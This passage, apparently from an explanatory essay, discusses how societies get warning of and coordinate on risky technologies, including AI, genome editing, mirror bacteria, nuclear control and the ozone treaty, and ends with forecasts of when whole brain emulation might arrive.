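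He argues partly from history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. If the people doing the work can be so wrong, outsiders will do worse, because a technology arrives when the best-informed team is ready, and most experts don't know what that team knows. Experts also tend to judge how far off a technology is by how hard the work feels with present tools, although better tools may soon make it easy.

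He also doubts that experts' long-range forecasts are well founded. In a survey of 352 AI researchers, some were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and gave an even chance of this within 121 years. Others were asked a nearly identical question about every *task*, and gave an even chance within 44 years. Readers of the essay pointed out that the order of the questions may explain part of the gap, but a government could hardly plan around either number.

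Finally, people can explain away any achievement. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, many decided that chess must need less intelligence than they had thought. Yudkowsky grants that they were partly right, which is why such evidence stays open to argument. He therefore tells people to stop waiting for a sign that would persuade everyone. If one did appear, he argues, the problem would no longer lack workers, and anyone who had waited would be too late to help much.

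His historical examples are striking partly because he chose them to be. As he admits, there is no story to tell about people who said "fifty years" and were right. The examples show that expert confidence is weak evidence of a long wait, but they can't show how often experts miss a technology two years away.

In a reply, Grace (2021) agrees that people underreact to danger around other people but denies that real alarms solve this problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a volunteer surrounded by calm actors stayed put even though a smoke alarm was ringing. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals. Grace thinks alarms save lives mostly because they wake people up, make an unbearable noise, and are backed by somebody with the authority to order everyone out.

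She isn't sure that embarrassment explains the experiment either. The students who stayed said they had taken the smoke for steam, smog or even a truth gas. In earlier work by the same psychologists, people were slower to help a stranger having a seizure if they believed others could hear it too, even though those others couldn't see what they did. A group that stays calm is also sometimes right that there is no danger.

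Her main disagreement is about what happens without an alarm. She thinks concern usually builds gradually, as someone mentions a worry, a few others look into it, and each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. Her examples are the ozone layer and genetic engineering. In the early 1970s a few biologists worried about combining DNA from different organisms, and by 1975 an international conference had agreed on precautions, although some scientists objected until the end.

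Governments agreed to cut CFCs 13 years after concern about the ozone layer began to build, but only 28 months after scientists announced the Antarctic hole, when nobody had yet proved that CFCs had caused it. Both writers can cite this history in their support. People did act on arguable evidence, as Grace expects, but they may have acted faster once they had something dramatic to point to. Grace suspects that people will agree to act too late on AI, so the two writers disagree more about whether anyone can shorten the delay than about how dangerous it is.

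Grace thinks people can get usable warning of a new technology by building an alarm for it. She recommends choosing a measurable benchmark before anyone has a reason to argue about it, agreeing with the relevant authorities what they will do when a technology reaches it, and publishing how far away it is. People who set a rule in advance also don't look frightened when others have to follow it. The alarm's usefulness depends largely on the benchmark. *AI Fire Alarm Scenarios*, a later forum post, defines an alarm as something that makes 90 percent of AI researchers sound more worried than a well-known author on the subject. A pollster could measure that, but the poll would record concern that had already spread and might leave little time to act.

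### Missed warnings and false alarms

Whoever builds an alarm has to decide how sensitive to make it. In an invented example, monitors follow 100 technologies, of which 5 will arrive within twenty years. Each alarm leads governments to spend $1 billion on preparation, and each arrival without an alarm costs $50 billion.

| Alarm sounds on | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed warnings | Share of alarms that are correct | Total cost |
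|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | 5 | 40 | 0 | 11% | $45 billion |
| Moderate evidence | 4 | 10 | 1 | 29% | $64 billion |
| Strong evidence | 2 | 1 | 3 | 67% | $153 billion |

The most sensitive alarm is the cheapest when a missed warning costs more than $31 billion, even though it is wrong eight times out of nine. If a missed warning costs between $5.5 billion and $31 billion, it is better to wait for moderate evidence, and if it costs less than that, for strong evidence.

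The table also assumes that governments keep responding after forty false alarms. If they ignored half of the alarms triggered by weak evidence, without knowing which ones mattered, the expected cost would rise to about $148 billion. Governments would have to act on the sensitive alarm at least 91 percent of the time for it to remain cheaper than always acting on one that waits for moderate evidence.

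Tornado warnings suggest that this loss of trust is real. Around three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States have been false alarms. In 2009, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared areas with different false-alarm rates. They estimated that tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 percent more people where the rate was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation. These figures don't carry over directly to new technologies, because families who hear a siren every spring may behave differently from ministers who read a report once a decade.

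False alarms do less damage if the first response is cheap. In the example, a $20 million study after each of the 45 alarms on weak evidence would cost $0.9 billion. Governments could then reserve expensive preparation for the technologies that still looked likely. The studies would have to be quick, since any time they take adds to the decision delay.

Astronomers already work this way. In January 2025 they calculated that asteroid 2024 YR4 had a slightly more than 1 percent chance of hitting Earth in December 2032. They had agreed years before that 1 percent would trigger a formal notice, so the International Asteroid Warning Network issued one, and observatories gave the asteroid more telescope time. The estimate reached about 3 percent in February and fell almost to zero within a week. Because the threshold was already set, nobody needed courage to raise the alarm, and if the odds had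 kept rising, space agencies would have had more than seven years to try to deflect the asteroid. But an asteroid follows known laws, and a few more nights of observation settled the matter. Physicists had much longer than that after April 1939, and many of them still doubted that a bomb was possible.

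## Whether preparation has to be global

Even a government that gets a usable warning and acts on it can't fully protect its country alone. Preparing alone helps less when more of the danger comes from how people in other countries use the technology. A country can write its own inheritance law for copied people, for example, but it can't keep a gas released abroad out of its own air.

Restraint in one country can also move the work to another. Since December 2015 the US Congress has used its yearly spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any treatment that gives an embryo heritable genetic changes. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York doctor, announced the birth of a boy after such a treatment, in which a donor's healthy mitochondria (small structures that power cells and carry a little DNA) replaced the mother's faulty ones. He told *New Scientist* that "there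 are no rules" in Mexico, where he had carried out part of the treatment.

### One actor among many

In 1859 many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia, and nearly all of them chose not to. Thomas Austin, a landowner who wanted something to hunt, thought a few rabbits "could do little harm" and released them. Their descendants stripped large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to explain the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several people all want what is best for everyone, and each judges separately whether an action would do more good than harm. If any of them can act alone, the action happens as soon as the most optimistic person approves of it, and that person is the most likely to have overestimated its value.

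If each of *n* independent groups has a probability *p* of wrongly going ahead, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Number of groups | Each has a 1% chance of going ahead | Each has a 5% chance of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 20 | 18% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

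In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, an action is harmful enough that each person has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking it for a good one. With four people, the chance that somebody acts is almost exactly 50 percent, and with five it is 58 percent. If the five took a majority vote instead, they would wrongly approve the action only about 3 percent of the time.

The calculation assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they all rely on the same report, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one of them is wrong grows more slowly with the number of groups. The calculation also assumes that every group means well. A firm or government that expects to profit is more likely to go ahead than the calculation allows for.

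National laws don't remove the problem. Even if every laboratory obeys its government, each country still decides separately, and the most optimistic country is the most likely to permit the work. This is the best argument for Sandberg's claim that the effort must be global.

But the same arithmetic shows that a treaty may not need every country. Suppose, with invented figures, that nineteen countries each have a 3 percent chance of using the technology and a twentieth has a 50 percent chance. With no agreement, the chance that at least one country uses it is 72 percent. A treaty that binds only the nineteen lowers this to 50 percent, while one that binds only the twentieth lowers it to 44 percent. Collecting signatures from countries that had no intention of using the technology may achieve very little.

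Requiring every country's consent creates the reverse problem, because a single country can block something useful. Bostrom and colleagues treat vetoes as another form of the unilateralist's curse. If a treaty takes effect only when 190 countries have ratified it, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly refusing, the treaty has about an 85 percent chance of failing.

Bostrom and colleagues advise people to hold back when others in the same position disagree, but they also raise the objection that mavericks began much of what people now regard as progress. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most colleagues with the same access would probably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this concession in defence of acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues' own reply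 to the objection is that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection is strongest where others can undo a mistake, as newspapers can by correcting a misleading leak. It is weaker for mistakes like the introduction of rabbits to Australia, which Australians have been trying to reverse for more than a century.

### The Baruch Plan

The most ambitious attempt at global control of a new technology began within a year of Hiroshima. In March 1946 a group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer gave the US State Department the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They thought inspectors could not keep atomic energy safe if countries still owned the dangerous parts of it. They therefore wanted a United Nations agency to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. The agency would spread its plants across several countries so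 that no country would gain a decisive lead if the arrangement collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's chosen representative, presented a harsher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that June. He told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Baruch wanted swift punishment for any country that broke the rules, with no Security Council veto. The United States would give up its bombs only in the last stage. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with all atomic weapons destroyed within three months and the veto left in place. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto.

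Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) conclude in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that there were several independent reasons for the plan to fail. One was that the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its uranium deposits at the start, while the Americans kept their weapons and could still walk away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that the Americans were asking to see both before deciding whether to play.

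Inspection was a deeper problem, because checks thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have revealed targets for American bombers. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in any case. American support was also weak, partly because officials expected to keep their monopoly for many years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the skill to use poor ore, but it tested a bomb in August 1949.

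An earlier start might not have helped. In 1944, five years before the Soviet test, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb project and begin negotiating. Roosevelt was not persuaded, and came to suspect that Bohr might be a security risk. That September two of the government's senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years, so the government had a fairly accurate estimate of the warning time. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that even clearer and better-informed policymaking would have produced an agreement. They think it would have taken something like a different Soviet leader, or two sides of equal strength.

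Zaidi and Dafoe also draw a more hopeful lesson, that governments will seriously consider radical proposals when a technology is frightening enough. In 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, officially offered to give them up. But officials can support such an offer cynically or briefly, and talks carry risks, such as giving away technical secrets. This lesson comes from a single case, which Zaidi and Dafoe know mostly from American records. They wrote partly with AI in mind, but caution that private firms develop AI and that outsiders would find it harder to check than uranium plants.

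### Heritable genome editing

A change to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm can pass to a child and all of the child's descendants. European governments prepared for this 15 years before scientists had a cheap and precise method of editing, which arrived in 2012. In 1997 the Council of Europe opened for signature the Oviedo Convention, which forbids any intervention intended to change the genome of a person's descendants. About thirty countries have ratified it, but China and the United States have not. Britain and Germany never signed it either, by most accounts because Britain found it too strict and Germany found it too lax, though both restrict the practice in their own laws.

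In December 2015 the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit in Washington. Its organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies until the method was safe and there was broad agreement in society. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had tried in private to talk him out of them, but none had made them public.

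The unilateralist's curse applies here almost exactly. If 300 laboratories can do something and each has a 1 percent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one will is 95 percent. He Jiankui broke Chinese rules from 2003 that forbade the use of edited embryos but carried no serious penalty. A wider treaty would have stopped him only if it had led China to enforce those rules. European governments had had 21 years since the Oviedo Convention, which was plenty of time, but they had used it mainly to bind countries that already agreed with them.

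Governments and scientists reacted quickly. Within four months of the announcement, eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a worldwide moratorium. A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019, and in 2021 China made implanting an edited embryo a crime. The same year, a committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended a confidential way for scientists to report work like He's. Nobody negotiated a treaty, but by then one hardly seemed necessary, since Françoise Baylis and colleagues had found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited pregnancies from edited embryos and that none expressly allowed them.

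That near-consensus has come under strain. South Africa published research guidelines in 2024 that set conditions for heritable editing, although an existing law appears to forbid it. In 2025 investors funded several American companies that hope to edit embryos. One of them, Preventive, raised about $30 million to study whether the method can be made safe. Such a company needs only one country that will let it edit embryos, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium.

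He Jiankui's experiment did limited damage because the gene edits can't spread by infection. As far as anyone knows, three children were born from it. Governments could wait for a breach, then punish it and tighten their laws, which is roughly the resilience Wildavsky recommended. That approach would be much more dangerous with an organism that spreads by itself.

### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in a left-handed or a right-handed form, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would consist entirely of the opposite forms. In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through many ecosystems and kill people, animals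 and plants. They judged the ability to make mirror bacteria "likely at least a decade away" and recommended that nobody try.

The warning had unusual authority because some of the 38 scientists behind it had wanted to make mirror bacteria. Kate Adamala and John Glass had begun working towards a mirror cell around 2018. They write in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they seldom favour limits on research but consider this an exception. The group wanted funders to refuse to fund the work and governments to consider new laws. It did not ask for new limits on most research into individual mirror-image molecules, which can be useful as medicines.

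Institutions have since moved faster than they did over CFCs, though mostly by issuing advice:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2025 | Participants at a biotechnology conference at Asilomar, California, sign a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would be safe |
| February 2026 | WHO publishes guidance for the public and describes a "window of opportunity" to act |
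| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers recommend a global forum to develop rules |
| July 2026 | The United States prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms |
| September 2026 | Scientists and policymakers meet in Singapore to develop recommendations |

UNESCO's bioethics committee has also called for a worldwide moratorium. But no binding global ban exists, and public funding rules don't cover most private work, as The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids making mirror organisms as weapons, but it allows peaceful research and has no inspectors. In The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady says he is disappointed that no moratorium followed immediately.

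The scientists have at least kept to their own advice so far. Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* attributes this to five conditions, all of which had to hold at once. The scientists agreed that nobody could contain the harm, their field was small enough to coordinate, its pioneers were willing to stop, investors had not put money into it, and no government had staked its position on developing the technology first. Several of these conditions could change within a decade. Think Global Health therefore argues that self-restraint is not enough and must become lasting policy. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends doing this in stages, with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as a medium-term step.

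Governments may take longer to agree on which research to ban than to agree on the danger. A ban on only finished mirror bacteria would allow every step except the last, while a ban that starts much earlier would block useful medicines. The Straits Times suggests that scrutiny should increase as research gets closer to a self-replicating organism. It also warns that there may be less time than the scientists estimated in 2024, because related research has advanced and AI could speed it up. Nobody can fully confirm the risks without making the organism, so governments would have to adopt a worldwide ban based on predictions, as the first countries to ban CFC spray cans did.

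### Why every country joined the ozone treaty

Only about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the last of the UN's members joined in 2009. Its negotiators had an easier task than Baruch did. A few chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, and once DuPont and its competitors had substitutes to sell, they had less reason to resist a ban. The US Environmental Protection Agency also estimated in the late 1980s that cutting CFCs would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them more than $1 trillion in benefits even if no other country joined, so the United States had its own reason to comply.

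The Montreal Protocol's trade rules gave other countries a reason to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990, and later stopped buying refrigerators and other goods that contained them. Suppose a non-member earns $300 million a year from exporting such refrigerators, and switching to a substitute would cost it $100 million a year. If members buy a fifth of its exports, it would lose $60 million a year by staying out, which is less than the cost of switching, so it doesn't join. If they buy half, it would lose $150 million, so it joins. Each country that joins also makes staying out more expensive for the remaining exporters that sell to it.

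The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, but China and India still refused to join because rich countries had caused most of the damage. In 1990 the rich countries agreed to a fund to pay for poorer countries' switch away from CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Enforcement was fairly easy, because anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Others traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell.

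| Condition | CFCs | Atomic energy in 1946 | Heritable genome editing | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few people can do it | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for now |
| A substitute exists | Yes | Not for the bomb | For most couples, testing embryos | Yes, other ways to make useful molecules |
| Outsiders lose trade | Yes | No | Hard to arrange, since patients travel | No trade exists yet |
| Poorer countries receive help | Yes | Access to atomic power, on paper | No | No |
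| Others can detect cheating | Yes, in the air | Only with intrusive inspection | Often only if somebody talks | Uncertain |

Judged by these conditions, mirror bacteria look like a better candidate for a universal treaty than genome editing, provided that governments negotiate while the field is still small and nobody earns money from it. In this case, starting early would make a global agreement easier to reach.

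### When fewer countries are enough

After Baruch's plan failed, governments controlled nuclear weapons piece by piece. In 1957 they set up the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had much weaker powers than Baruch wanted. From 1975 a group that began with seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, coordinated limits on nuclear exports. The United States and the Soviet Union limited some of their own missiles in the SALT agreements of the 1970s, which ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* presents as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more practical than a worldwide monopoly. But limiting mirror bacteria to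 nine laboratories would still be a disaster. Nine nuclear powers count as a success only because countries can own nuclear weapons without using them.

Controlling an input can take the place of a treaty if the input is scarce. In the 1940s the United States secretly tried to buy up the world's high-grade uranium ore, but the Soviet Union found enough uranium in poorer ores and in the parts of Europe it occupied. The attempt may have done harm, because Groves's confidence in it gave officials one more reason not to negotiate. For mirror bacteria, Adamala and colleagues suggest considering whether to monitor sales of certain specialised materials. A handful of suppliers could start doing this sooner than 190 parliaments could ratify a treaty, but it would work only until somebody else learned to make the materials.

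National rules can also spread without a treaty. In 1984 a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed that scientists should not grow human embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days. Britain made this law in 1990, and at least a dozen countries adopted the same limit. The limit was simple to copy, and for decades it did not restrict research in practice, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the laboratory that long.

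A smaller agreement may also be safer because it comes sooner. In an invented example, 100 laboratories become able to make something dangerous, and each one outside any agreement has a 0.5 percent chance of making it each year. If a universal treaty comes two years late, those 200 laboratory-years of risk give a 63 percent chance of disaster. If an agreement covers 90 of the laboratories from the first day, the risk takes twenty years to reach that level, and members can use the time to persuade the other ten. The advantage is smaller if those ten stayed out because they are keen to go ahead, and each has a 5 percent chance a year. Waiting two years for the universal treaty then gives about an 85 percent chance of disaster, and under the smaller agreement the risk reaches that level in just under four years.

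## Whole brain emulation: when it might arrive and what would announce it

The time left to reach any agreement on whole brain emulation (WBE), universal or partial, depends on when emulation arrives and on which part of the research delays it longest.

### Recording, mapping and modelling

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record its activity, map its wiring and build a model that fits both.

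Researchers can record from neurons in living animals with electrodes, which pick up each pulse, or spike, that a nearby neuron fires. Electrodes damage tissue, though, and reach a few thousand neurons at most. Researchers can also alter neurons genetically so that they glow when active, then film up to about a million of them in a mouse's cortex through a microscope. However, the glow changes too slowly to show every spike.

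Mapping a brain destroys it, because technicians preserve it chemically and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. They photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the software's mistakes, a job called proofreading.

In the model, each neuron is a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as how quickly it recovers after a spike and how strongly each connection affects it. The map shows which neurons to connect, and the recordings help set the numbers. If a map shows fifty contacts between one neuron and another, nobody can tell from the map alone how many spikes from the first will make the second fire, or whether that number changes when the animal is hungry. Researchers test the finished model against recordings they set aside. They also connect it to a virtual or robotic body and compare its behaviour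 with the animal's.

### Sandberg's estimate

Sandberg estimated when all this might be possible for a human brain. He used a Monte Carlo model, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs and counts the results. Each of his 100,000 runs is one possible future, with these inputs:

| Input | How the model chooses it |
|---|---|
| Detail that the emulation must reproduce | Centred on the detailed electrical behaviour of neurons, but sometimes coarser and sometimes down to molecules |
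| Money for computing | $1 million to $1 billion, with $1–10 million as likely as $100 million–$1 billion |
| Computing power per dollar | An S-shaped curve fitted to a random sample of past data, so that progress eventually levels off |
| Start of large-scale scanning research | Any year in the next 30, all equally likely |
| Time to develop scanning | About 10 years from that start, with a standard deviation of 10 |
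| Time to learn how to turn scans into working models | Counted from the same start, with a standard deviation of 30 years |

The detail determines how much computing power one human brain needs. The hardware is ready in the year when

computing power per dollar × budget = computing power needed,

and

year of arrival = the latest of the years in which hardware, scanning and neuroscience are ready.

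In a hypothetical timeline, research starts in 2030, scanning works by 2042, neuroscientists can interpret the scans by 2050, and the project can afford the computing in 2061. Hardware is the last requirement met, so emulation arrives that year. If the neuroscience instead takes until 2075 and nothing else changes, emulation arrives in 2075, 14 years after the computing became affordable.

Among the runs in which emulation arrived, it came by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters. It came before 2040 in only 2.4 percent. Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of these runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. In 20 percent of all runs, computing power levelled off too soon and emulation never arrived.

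The median of 2064 therefore applies only if emulation arrives. Counting the failed runs, the chance by 2064 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. This figure still assumes that researchers can eventually solve the neuroscience. For someone who gives that an even chance, the figure falls to 20 percent.

Sandberg also tried other assumptions about computing, and they move the result a long way:

| Assumption about computing | First quarter of arrivals by | Median | Three quarters by | Runs that never arrive | Last requirement |
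|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, progress levels off | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | 20% | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% |
| Older data, progress levels off | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | 51% | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% |
| Steady exponential growth without a limit | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | None because of a limit on computing | Usually hardware |

The older data give an earlier median but make emulation less likely. Only 49 percent of those runs succeed, so the overall chance by 2074 is about 37 percent, lower than the main version's chance by 2064. In the last row, removing the limit on progress delays emulation by half a century, because a steady exponential curve follows the slow average growth of many decades and misses the faster growth after 2000.

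Robin Hanson objected to this part of the model on his blog, Overcoming Bias, when the first version appeared with a median of 2059. He complained that the model forces the cost of computing to level off at a permanent floor, which it approaches by about 2040. Sandberg concedes that a physical limit need not set a minimum price, since a rich enough civilisation might pay more.

The 2064 median comes from the 2014 model, though some later texts credit it to Sandberg and Bostrom's earlier roadmap for the field, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). *Whole Brain Emulation* estimates when computers would be powerful enough for emulation, for example 2019 with a simple model of spiking neurons and 2033 with a more detailed electrical model.

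Sandberg warns readers not to take the dates too seriously, because the model mostly combines his own guesses. He is least sure about the neuroscience. Planners usually estimate a project's length from similar past projects, but nobody will know which ones resemble this one until much of the work is done. The model also ignores the cost of electricity. In most runs an emulation used far more energy than a living brain, and in some it used more than the world's electricity production, so if computing is the obstacle, emulation might come later than the model indicates.

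### How much warning each obstacle gives

For anyone deciding when to prepare, it matters more which requirement comes last than whether the median is 2059 or 2064.

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, scientists will already know how to scan a brain and turn the scan into a working model. They will have emulated smaller animals and will be waiting for a computer powerful enough to emulate a person. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse's, which is a little over ten doublings. If the computing needed grows in proportion to the number of neurons, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years, then on the same budget a human emulation would follow a mouse emulation by about 20 years and a fruit fly emulation by about 38.

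A government could shorten this wait by spending more. A thousandfold increase in the budget, from $1 million to $1 billion, is equivalent to ten doublings, so it would remove nearly all of the 20 years between mouse and human. A project might also accept a slow emulation first. One that ran a hundred times slower than a living brain would be affordable about 13 years before a full-speed one, and would give everyone else that much notice of the full-speed version.

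If neuroscience is the last requirement to be met, a breakthrough can immediately turn years of stored scans and cheap computing into working emulations. There may then be a hardware overhang, meaning more computing power than one emulation needs. In the invented run that ended in 2075, the computing had been affordable for 14 years, during which the amount a given sum could buy doubled seven times. The money that would have run one emulation in 2061 could therefore run 128 in 2075, or perhaps one that thinks up to 128 times as fast.

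Sandberg's model measures the overhang as the number of emulations $1 million could run on the day the first one works. He chose that sum because an emulation at roughly that price starts to compete with a human worker. When hardware is the last piece to arrive, $1 million runs at most one emulation. When scanning or neuroscience is last, the number is most often below 1,000, but the highest quarter of results reach several billion. The most extreme cases combine a surprisingly simple brain with a late breakthrough, and he is unsure how seriously to take them.

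Scanning is least often the last technology to mature, but it brings a different problem. If researchers can scan only a few brains at first, those few people could become the templates for a very large number of emulations.

80,000 Hours relies on a roundworm emulation to give warning of a human one. Sandberg could agree that the worm will come first but disagree about how long a human emulation would take to follow. If the scanners and computers needed for human brains already exist by then, it might follow within a few years. The two views differ mainly on what will hold researchers back. 80,000 Hours suggests that if emulation works by scanning a brain and simulating it accurately, the limits will probably be scanning and computing, and ignorance of neuroscience will matter less. But in more than a third of Sandberg's runs, neuroscience is the limit.

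### What is holding researchers back now

The worm is evidence against the more comfortable view, because researchers have had its wiring map and enough computing power for decades, yet nobody has a faithful emulation of it. *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report on brain emulation, notes that a computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons.

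Researchers lack data on what the worm's neurons do. According to Schons, the best recordings cover about half of the neurons in a worm that is held still, and less than a third in one that can move. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second and twists into shapes that tracking software can't follow. Schons says this partly to defend the field. An animal with more neurons can be easier to record, so the first successful emulation may well be of a fish or a fly, and critics shouldn't read too much into the lack of an emulated worm. But an observer who waits for a worm emulation could miss the first real sign.

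The hardware needed to emulate a human brain is closer than many people might expect. Schons estimates that simulating a mouse brain with the simplest digital neurons would take about 20 graphics processors, the chips that also run AI, and a human brain about 20,000. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on a supercomputer with 14,000 such chips. The simulation ran 120 times slower than a real brain and covered about five minutes of brain activity. The chips spent much of their time waiting for signals from one another.

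This was a test of computing, not an emulation. The researchers guessed the wiring from a medical scan of one author's brain. The scan was about a million times too coarse to show single cells, and the simulation gave each neuron five to ten times too few connections. With an accurate map of the wiring and the right settings for each neuron, they could have run a far more interesting simulation on the same machine.

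Zanichelli and colleagues also find that a shortage of data limits today's models more than computing does. They see mapping a mammal's brain as hard but possible, because preserved tissue keeps for as long as the work takes. Recording every neuron in a living mammal may remain impossible for the foreseeable future. By Schons's figures, microscopes can now film a million neurons about 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion measurements a second in a mouse, 700 times as many, and 17 trillion in a human, 860,000 times as many.

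Researchers will therefore probably have to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, its connections and the molecules in it. They would learn the rules for doing this in flies and fish, where they can measure nearly everything, and then apply them to larger brains. Nobody can do this reliably yet. If it stays difficult while scanning and computing improve, neuroscience will be the last of the three to be ready, and people will get less warning before emulation arrives than if scanning or computing were last.

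Hardware could still be the obstacle. Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs, and if it has to track individual proteins, 20,000 processors will be far too few. In Sandberg's model, emulation is unlikely to be feasible at all if it needs much more detail than that.

### Indicators in 2008 and now

An observer can follow each requirement separately. In a report, Zanichelli and colleagues compared the field in 2025 with the field in 2008, when the roadmap appeared. According to the report's website, Sandberg has called it the most useful quantitative update he has seen, though he was also one of the experts they consulted.

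| Indicator | Around 2008 | 2025 or 2026 | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per reconstructed neuron | About $16,500, for the worm map of 1986 | About $100 in fish larvae; about $1,000 in rodents for proofreading alone | Scanning |
| Finished connectomes | One worm, pieced together from several animals | About ten worms, a fly larva and adult flies of both sexes | Scanning |
| Neurons recorded at once with electrodes | A few hundred | Several thousand | Neuroscience |
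| Neurons filmed at once by their glow | A few thousand | About a million | Neuroscience |
| Animals with at least 90% of their neurons recorded at once | None | None; the closest are about 80% of a fish larva's brain and half of a worm's neurons | Neuroscience |
| Whole-brain emulations that match the living animal in tests | None | None | All |
| People working directly on emulation | No count | Fewer than 500 | All |

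Scanning has advanced fastest, but the row for tested emulations hasn't changed, so judging by the cost of maps alone could overstate progress toward emulation. We would expect this pattern whether a breakthrough in neuroscience comes late or never comes.

The number of people working on whole brain emulation is a useful sign because a large project would have to recruit before it could achieve much. If a government or company set out to emulate a human brain, several hundred specialists would probably change jobs within a year or two, and their colleagues would notice because the field is so small.

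The row for emulations needs a clear test. The website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) sets a minimum standard. An emulation must include nearly all of an animal's neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections, distinguish different types of cell and run on the timescale of individual spikes. A model that meets this standard is only a candidate, because researchers still have to check how well it predicts what the animal does.

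Researchers now have one good way to check whether they can work out what neurons do partly from how they are connected. A team from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in a single fish larva while it responded to various scenes, then preserved its brain and scanned the wiring. In March 2025 they published the recordings as a public test of how well a model can predict the fish's brain activity. Schons expected the matching wiring map in 2026. If models that use the map predict the activity much better than models without it, that will be evidence that the approach works. For anyone worried about a sudden breakthrough, this result will be more informative than the price of the next map.

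### Schons's costs and dates

Schons gives the most detailed recent forecast. He thinks researchers could accurately emulate a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's, within three to eight years for about $100 million. If that works, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions.

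He says the costs could easily be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten more years, and the human brain another 20 to 50. His range for a human emulation therefore runs from the late 2040s to almost 2100, which includes most of Sandberg's main estimate.

Whether his earliest date is realistic depends a good deal on the cost of mapping a brain. Mapping a whole brain for $1 billion would require a cost of no more than about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent per neuron for a human. The cost per neuron fell from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in 2025, halving about every five years. At that pace it would reach one cent in the 2090s.

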